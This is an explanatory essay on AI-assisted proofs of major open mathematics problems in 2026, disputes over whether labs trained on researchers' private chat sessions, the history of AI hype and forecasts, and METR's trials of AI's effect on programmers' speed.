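The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let *P*(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*, and let li(*x*) be the standard estimate of that number, the integral of 1/ln *t* from 0 to *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for all *x* above 2,657

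|*P*(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* ln *x* / (8π).

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate must be within about 1.1 million of that.

Alpöge announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared a draft of a rival proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Masullo's proof as a different argument that is, by his account, far from ready.

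Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, shows that the proof built on earlier work. His timeline begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, and he says the argument descends from a method developed by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's method settles a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree *d* can have at most *d* zeros. If each zero counts *m* times, as 3 counts twice in (*x* − 3)², there can be at most *d*/*m* different ones, which is a much tighter limit. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

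Claude suggested using theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one repetition. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand when *X* is a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also says he steered the work towards combining two ideas, one of them already new, before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was a collaboration, and it's hard for outsiders to separate the two contributions.

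Experts cannot yet say how original the proof is. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The mathematician Kit Yates thinks this may be his subject's "Move 37", a reference to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must give people insight, which this one so far does not. Even if they are right that it should not be called a proof, that gives no reason to think that Claude copied anything.

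In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tries to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof is spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps connect different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs, three of which were found by people. Zador concludes that Claude succeeded by searching very widely, as the chess computer Deep Blue did, and reports that mathematicians have so far seen no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

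The measurements are rough. Zador is not a mathematician, and software assigned whole files to fields largely by file name. Nobody has yet simplified the Riemann proof, so some of its breadth may be unnecessary. A wide search also does not rule out new ideas.

### Two more late results

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, they also complained that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit. As with sphere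 packing, the dispute was about credit for earlier work, and the experts agreed that the theorem was new.

In December Anthropic published a much shorter proof, by an internal Claude model, that settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms vectors and respects addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, at least two, every operator maps some smaller subspace, such as a line, into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the standard infinite version of ordinary space, also maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. The model constructed a counterexample, so the answer is no. The website Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that the paper is five pages long and that computer checkers accepted a formal version. If a model can settle such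 a question in five pages, breadth and length cannot fully explain what models do.

### Whether recombination counts against the models

The stored-answer version of the contamination objection cannot explain these results unless somebody had already found the solutions and those solutions had reached the labs, perhaps through unpublished work that mathematicians shared with a chatbot. The near-copy version might explain the solutions to some of the easier Erdős problems, which resemble problems already solved. It is much less plausible for problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, since they would have tried any standard routine early on.

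Much of the work was recombination. Kun and Thom supplied two main parts of the non-sofic proof, Yuen's paper was the starting point for another, and the unit-distance construction used existing number theory. Howlett attributes such results to a model's "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" and sees no profound intellectual leap in them.

But human mathematicians work this way too. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he relied on Ken Ribet's earlier proof that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. In March 2026 Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. He said this in advance, and he treated a new connection as comparable to a new theory. A critic who now dismisses the proof as only recombination is using a stricter standard than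 Tao did.

Solving an open problem by combining known theorems takes more than patience. If a field has 10,000 useful theorems, they form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, and each group can be put together in many ways. A model with the equivalent of three hours to think cannot try them all, so it needs some ability to tell which combinations are promising. In a person, that ability is a large part of what people call mathematical talent.

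A fairer reason to discount the results is that a model is trained on a far wider range of writing than any person has read, so finding a link between distant fields may take less ingenuity for the model than for a specialist who knows only one of them. Judging the model by how clever a person would need to be to find the same link can therefore overstate its ability. Researchers could measure this effect by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes one of the two fields, but nobody has done so at this scale.

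Solving an open problem also doesn't test whether a model can ask good questions, because people posed the problem. Gromov invented the concept of a sofic group, and Weiss asked the question that Astra answered. People also posed the Riemann hypothesis, the unit-distance problem and the invariant subspace problem. Stronger evidence against the recombination objection would be a concept that first appeared in a model's work and was then adopted by mathematicians because it helped them with other problems. The Riemann proof may contain such a concept, but mathematicians can't tell until they understand the proof.

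## Disputes over unpublished research shared with AI labs

A model's proof of an open problem is good evidence of its ability only if the lab had not already received a solution or part of one. Searching the published literature cannot establish this, because many researchers now work out unfinished ideas in the labs' own products. Even if a draft exists only in a chat session, the company that runs the product has a copy. If the company trains a later model on that copy, the training data may include a key step in solving a problem that everyone else considers open.

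A session that contains a full solution would contaminate the test in the ordinary sense. More often, a session would contain a promising approach or part of an argument, which would help the model without giving it the answer. In 2026 this possibility led to public disputes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which sessions a lab can train on

OpenAI may train on what people type into personal accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless they opt out, according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026). In July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reported that by default OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, the versions for healthcare and teachers, or the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Customers can choose to share their data. If two mathematicians typed the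 same draft into ChatGPT, one on a personal subscription and the other on a university licence, only the first would have to change a setting to keep it out of training.

TokenFeed's *OpenAI explains how it learns from you while forgetting you* gives the setting's name as "Improve the model for everyone" and describes a filter that masks personal information before training. That filter would leave the mathematics in a draft intact.

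Labs disclose little about what they do with the sessions afterwards. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, complains that nobody outside the labs can tell what using data to "improve model performance" means. This matters because the experiments on contamination suggest that a model would probably forget one draft from early in pretraining, while material from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning is more likely to last. A year-long project also produces many drafts of the same argument, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

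### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

The best-documented dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∆*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and *f* is an outside force such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time.

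The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement allows four ways to settle the question. Options A and B are proofs that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unbounded space (A) or in a space that repeats (B). Options C and D are examples of blowup in those same two settings, and may include a smooth outside force. Setting the viscosity ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

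Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published a possible method for proving options C and D. They combine infinitely many layers of flow into a single flow that blows up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, and the next step was to make the force smooth.

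### From the first drafts to the announcement

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up that step with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They worked privately, without any agreement between their employers. They used Claude and Codex, and Buckmaster writes that they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. They made slow progress for most of a year. On 15 August they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and on 22 August they verified the proof in Lean.

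OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. On 28 August it began training a new internal model. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they had the model try all the open ones. The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any of the problems. Nobody has publicly explained how it started. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace it and found no source outside OpenAI, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts by the people involved.

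OpenAI ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It gave options A and B to some groups of agents and options C and D to others. It also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours proving that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further trained version of the model when it was ready.

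On 3 September, while the agents were running, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour. He mentioned work he would soon publish but did not describe the method. The mathematician asked for details "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power.

The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after starting. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the argument in Lean and check it. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. Willison estimates that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts Navier–Stokes alone at about $6.5 million.

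On 6 September Buckmaster spoke twice with people at OpenAI, including Sébastien Bubeck. Bubeck was lead author on *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and now leads the company's mathematics team. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their papers late the next day, along with Buckmaster's account of the calls. OpenAI published its proof on 8 September.

### What Buckmaster asked and what OpenAI answered

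According to Buckmaster, OpenAI first told him that its researchers had simply given the model the problem statement. During the calls he learned that a whole team had worked on the problem and had tried several approaches. He asked when they had sent the first prompt, and they eventually agreed that they had sent it after news of his work reached the company.

He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions or given it access to them. The answer was that the model "did not look up user data". He asked again about training and got no answer.

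OpenAI answered more fully on 8 September. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before publication, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. De-identified data has had names and other identifying details removed.

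OpenAI denies direct access to the pair's Codex sessions but does not rule out that they were used in training. Buckmaster writes that he does not know whether OpenAI used his data and is "not accusing anyone of anything". Nobody has shown that the sessions were in the training data, or that the model would have failed without them. In their published accounts, neither side specifies which type of Codex account the pair used or whether they had turned training off, though either detail could rule out training on the sessions.

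Buckmaster's criticism became more pointed after he read that OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. He took this as an admission that the company had used data from after his result. That is possible, because the pair had their Euler proof by 15 August. But OpenAI said only when it trained the model, and a company can train a model on text it collected months earlier.

The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster writes that Bubeck twice asked to leave Alpöge off a joint paper because he works at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations against him "false and inflammatory" without addressing them individually. The calls in dispute took place after the agents had found the proof, so they have no bearing on where the ideas in the proof came from.

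### How similar the results are

| Result | Friction | Outside force | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckmaster and Alpöge: Euler | None | Smooth | Published with a Lean check |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge: a modified Navier–Stokes | Weaker than in the prize problem | Not stated | Unpublished, Lean check unfinished |
| OpenAI: Euler | None | None | Announced as a step towards Navier–Stokes |
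| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | Full | Smooth | Published with a Lean check |

The pair had not solved the prize problem, so the model could not have recalled a solution from their sessions. At most, the sessions could have supplied a method. OpenAI's Euler result was also stronger than the pair's, because it concerned blowup without a force, while theirs concerned blowup with a smooth force. A force of zero is smooth, so the first result implies the second, but not the reverse.

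The methods for Navier–Stokes were closer. OpenAI stresses that the proofs differ significantly, but according to eChai Ventures, Scientific American reported that Bubeck acknowledged a similar method. After reading part of OpenAI's proof, Alpöge thought it resembled another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found but not published. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing blowup with a smooth force, and he doubts that a model given only the problem statement would settle on that route within days.

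This justifies asking questions, but it is weak evidence that the idea came from the sessions. Both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, which OpenAI's agents could have read online, so some resemblance was likely anyway. The problem statement includes the smooth-force route, and OpenAI assigned agents to all four options, so it did not need to guess which was right.

### Andreas Thom's ChatGPT sessions

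The group theorist Andreas Thom has a similar complaint about one of Astra's August results, a proof that a non-sofic group exists. Astra built the proof on Thom's published work with Gábor Kun and added the step that matches separate expanders. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing that matching problem with ChatGPT.

Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the model could access them while it worked on the proof. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes OpenAI's full reply: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom thinks this answers only the question about direct access. After OpenAI chose more careful wording in the Navier–Stokes case, he called the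 reply unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest.

The overlap here is more specific than in the Navier–Stokes case, because the conversations concerned the step that was missing from the literature. Even failed attempts could have shown a model which approach to try. Thom was also surprised that Astra chose his approach, since most researchers had preferred one based on quantum games. He had turned off training on 29 June, about a month before OpenAI announced the result, but his earlier chats may have been used.

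Still, Thom does not claim to have proof. A model might have identified the same missing step from his published papers with Kun. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), summarising an article in The Verge, reports his argument that removing a name from a conversation does not remove the mathematical idea. He wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant data, because only the company can check whether it used his work.

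### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Anthropic faced a dispute of its own in September 2026, when it announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported his complaint in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

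Anthropic denied more than OpenAI did. In September the company said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. If both statements are true, neither training on transcripts nor direct access by that team can explain the match. Mestre's explanation could still hold, because a biologist who knows which enzymes look promising can tell the agents where to search without reading anyone's transcript.

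Independent rediscovery is also more plausible here than for an intricate proof, because the enzyme system exists in nature and two teams that search the same DNA sequences for the same features should sometimes both find it. The agents worked for a combined total of almost 20,000 hours, which is enough for a very wide search. But a match with the Copenhagen work would be less surprising if people had already narrowed the search to the right place.

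### Four ways an idea can travel

These disputes are difficult to settle because four different histories can lead to the same result, and each leaves a different record.

| Route | What happened | Record that would help to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The lab trained the model on the sessions | The training data for each version of the model, with dates |
| Direct access | Agents or staff opened the sessions during the project | Logs of every file, database and page they opened |
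| Human hints | Someone who knew about the work steered the model | Every prompt, with its time, and staff messages about the rival work |
| Independent rediscovery | The model reached the idea from public material | The agents' complete working, together with the other three records |

In the Navier–Stokes case, OpenAI acknowledges one human hint, the rumour. Even a false rumour can be useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach and worth several million dollars of computing. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can be enough for someone to send agents looking for it. A hint about which way the answer goes would help more. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up, so learning that they do would have saved a researcher years of trying to prove the opposite.

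It is unclear whether OpenAI had such a hint. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto who considers the suspicion about training unfair, wrote that the company had pursued a path based partly on rumours of a promising strategy. But Glazer heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which would have pointed towards the wrong options, A and B. Dated prompts and internal messages could settle this. OpenAI writes that it offered to show the pair all its prompts, whereas Buckmaster mentions seeing one.

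De-identification makes it harder to check whether Buckmaster's drafts entered the training data. But even if OpenAI can no longer connect a conversation to his account, it can search the data for distinctive formulas from the drafts. A search by meaning, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues ran on Olmo 3's data, could also find reworded versions. An outside examiner could run these searches without publishing the data or the drafts.

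Finding a draft would still not prove that the model needed it. To test this, researchers could give the same prompts to a version of the model from before the sessions, or to a model from a company that had no access to them. If either model found the same proof, training on the sessions would not have been necessary. Failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model may be weaker overall. The agents' written reasoning would also help, but it can leave out where an idea came from, so a convincing derivation is not enough to show that the model didn't use the draft.

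In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University urges mathematicians to demand from OpenAI a dated account of the agents, training data and prompts behind the proof. On the evidence so far, the rumour, the published method and a very large search are enough to explain the Navier–Stokes result. Training on the pair's drafts remains possible but unproven.

Researchers could also measure the risk without waiting for another dispute, by inventing several hundred small mathematical results. They would type a randomly chosen half into accounts that allow training and keep the other half offline. If later models did better on the half that had been typed in, that would be strong evidence that ideas from private sessions reach new models. Equal performance on both halves would be reassuring about brief exchanges, but less so about a year of shared drafts.

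## The hype cycle and the record of lab claims

Most of what the public knows about frontier models comes from the companies that sell them. Those companies also hold many of the records that could confirm or refute their claims, as the disputes over private chat sessions show. Outsiders can still compare a lab's past predictions with what happened, and they can look at how models perform on paid work, where memorized benchmark answers are little help.

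### The hype cycle

A hype cycle is a pattern in which excitement about a new technology runs far ahead of its uses, collapses when the technology disappoints, and partly recovers as people learn what it is good for. Gartner, an American research and consulting firm, has published charts of the pattern since 1995. Its curve plots expectations over time in five stages: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs on the curve.

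Many technologies don't follow the hype cycle. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, went through Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies. Many appeared for only one year, and only a handful, such as cloud computing, passed through the stages in roughly the expected order. In 2024 The Economist estimated that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to gloom to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

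The hype cycle also describes opinion, which can change independently of what the models can do. Gartner put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough by mid-2025. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Customers may have had good reasons to be disappointed, but their disappointment was a poor predictor of what the next models would do.

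### The AI winters

AI has had two long slumps, known as AI winters, and both followed predictions much like today's. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists several of these predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

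Programs of that period worked on small, tidy problems and failed on larger ones. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill said so in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, which then ended most of its support for AI at universities. In the United States the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cancelled a speech-recognition programme worth about $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University.

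AI funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written if-then rules. DARPA promised self-driving military vehicles and a software co-pilot, and a Japanese government project aimed to build computers that could hold a conversation. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed in unforeseen cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed in 1987, and DARPA soon made deep cuts to its AI spending.

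In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. A computer did so in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Whether a predicted event comes a few months late or several decades late matters a great deal.

### Who gains from strong claims

Investors will pay more for a company that might automate most work than for one that sells a good writing tool, and the labs need that money for data centres. Talented researchers want to join the lab they expect to automate most work first, and lawmakers listen more to a company whose product could change the world. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, remarks that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman talk to investors about the Messiah and to Congress about Lucifer. It reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before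 using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor.

A declaration of AGI can also change what one company owes another. OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to its technology only until OpenAI's board decided it had reached AGI. The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to a system able to earn about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration. Greg Brockman offered his view of GPT-6 Astra as a personal belief, not as a declaration under a contract.

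Smaller companies exaggerate too. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank CFG, finds real technical breakthroughs alongside inflated valuations and widespread "AI washing", in which firms overstate how much AI their products contain.

Some incentives push the labs towards modest claims. Their safety policies commit them to extra precautions once a model passes certain thresholds, including ones for speeding up AI research, so a company may prefer to report that a model has not reached them. A lab that cared only about sales would also be unlikely to ask Congress to delay its most valuable use of a new model, although a rule that also binds its rivals hurts it less.

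Critics have interests of their own. Gary Marcus has written six books about AI and cognitive science, publishes a widely read newsletter and has long promoted a rival approach to building AI. Academics who lost funding and students to language models have reasons to hope that the models fail. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence that the speaker did not select, though they don't determine whether a particular claim is true.

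### Reading too much into a model's insides

The pressure to make large claims also affects published research. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues argued that researchers were presenting ordinary statistical patterns as signs of human-like intelligence. Their main example was a viral 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who fed place names to language models and used a simple formula, called a linear probe, to read the places' latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. Many readers concluded that the models had learned a map of the world.

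Altmeyer and his co-authors recovered a rough map from an untrained network. They mixed the true coordinates of places in ten countries half and half with random noise, added many columns of irrelevant random numbers, and passed everything through a small network with random parameters. A linear probe on the network's output still roughly predicted the locations of places it had not been fitted to. The probe worked because the information was in the input, and a large enough set of random combinations of the inputs preserves some of it.

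The comparison is less damaging than it first looks, because the untrained network received noisy coordinates, whereas a language model receives only a name and has to supply the location from what it learned. Altmeyer and colleagues reply, correctly, that a model trained on Wikipedia was exposed to plenty of text that correlates with coordinates, but that means the model learned something the untrained network had not. Their argument also covers only correlation, but in Anthropic's experiment with the Dallas question, altering the model's internal features changed its answer, so the model was using them.

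The paper is more persuasive about how researchers behave. It cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norms for science, including disinterestedness and organised scepticism, and describes how commercial stakes and overloaded peer review work against both. Larger training sets, it adds, make it harder to trace whether a model has memorised something. It also describes an experiment in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI system was helping them. If belief alone can improve performance, users' reports are weak evidence that a model is useful.

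### Dated predictions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve predictions, and only one of those had come true. The table includes those five and some predictions by sceptics.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2016 | AI will outdo radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Missed |
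| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and change companies' output | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed, but true inside one lab by September 2026 |
| Various | AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Came true in July 2025 |
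| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong within about a year |
| Gary Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025, and agents will be unreliable | Right on AGI, largely right on agents |

The one-in-five record is weaker evidence against the optimists than it looks, because the Ledger's website covers famous predictions, which tend to be bold, and marks a forecast as missed whether the event comes six months late or never. Altman had also written only that agents "may" join the workforce.

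Amodei's prediction shows how much the scoring method matters. By September 2026, 18 months after he made it, AI was completing 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, and Huxiu puts the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI at 80–90%. He was about a year too early for the labs and further off for everyone else. In February 2026, one popular tool, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work.

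### GPT-5 and GPT-6

GPT-5 is a clear example of a product that fell short of expectations. In 2023, a widely shared post claimed that OpenAI expected GPT-5 to be AGI. The day before its release in August 2025, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, and at the launch he compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users thought it was a modest improvement, or worse than the model they were used to. Altman said at the time that it was not AGI, because it could not keep learning after its release.

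Some critics were right about GPT-5's publicity, but they treated one disappointing release as evidence about the years ahead and concluded that progress had stalled. In September 2025 Marcus published a New York Times article headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking". Twelve months later an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Brockman's claim about GPT-6 Astra is harder to judge because he didn't say which definition of AGI he meant. If he meant the one in OpenAI's charter, which is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, the test is what happens in workplaces. In OpenAI's own launch figures, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. Memory of well-documented old flaws may explain part of that gap. The new version may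 also be harder, because it was built to replace a test that no longer separated the best models.

Other claims about AGI are too vague to be proved wrong. When Demis Hassabis changed roles at Google in August 2026, he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. His later estimate of two to three years is more useful because people can check whether it was right.

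### Most forecasters expected too little

A fairer way to score forecasts is to include ordinary ones as well as famous ones and measure how far off each was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the 18 months to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

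| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
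| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

*Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person.*

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's fast progress would continue, so he often chose a forecast midway between that trend and the slower one before it. He also expected scores to rise linearly, but they tend to rise exponentially at first. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly.

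The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, and AI did it in 2026. Todd himself had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

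Contamination could have inflated the first two rows of the table, since both are benchmark scores. It cannot have produced the revenue or the solutions to open problems, which forecasters also underestimated. But Todd was scoring a small set of questions, some of them his own, and his article defends his earlier argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Revenue also depends on what customers hope to get, not only on what they get. The forecast he thinks may have been too optimistic was for frontier-lab revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

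*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that many readers dismissed as science fiction, provides an independent check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd's range is 70–90%. At 65%, a development the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months, and at 75% it would take 16. Revenue was higher than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

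So the scorecards are consistent. The most confident people in the industry typically predicted advances months too early, while most other forecasters, including a thousand AI researchers, predicted them years too late. Both groups largely agreed, correctly, that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment.

### Trials of programmers' speed

AI companies make their biggest claims about programming, and a nonprofit evaluator has measured AI's effect on it in randomised trials. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Most of the developers used models such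 as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could solve about 62% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic.

METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
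| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so the new results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they are probably too low and calls them an unreliable signal. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part.

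A small amount of this can distort the result considerably. Suppose developers hold back one task in five, that AI would have halved the time on those, and that all the tasks take equally long without it. If the measured saving on the other tasks is 4%, the true saving is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%,

more than three times the measured one. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a pattern of this kind among the tasks that developers did submit. The average saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%, though the highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably too high.

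For other problems, the direction of the bias is harder to determine. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long the task had taken. Some wrote better documentation when they had AI, which a measure of time does not capture, and one never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Both trials predate the models of late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer public models are much more capable, and that evaluators find it increasingly difficult to measure by how much. But even read generously, the trials suggest time savings of perhaps a fifth by early 2026, when the leading models were solving about 80% of SWE-bench Verified.

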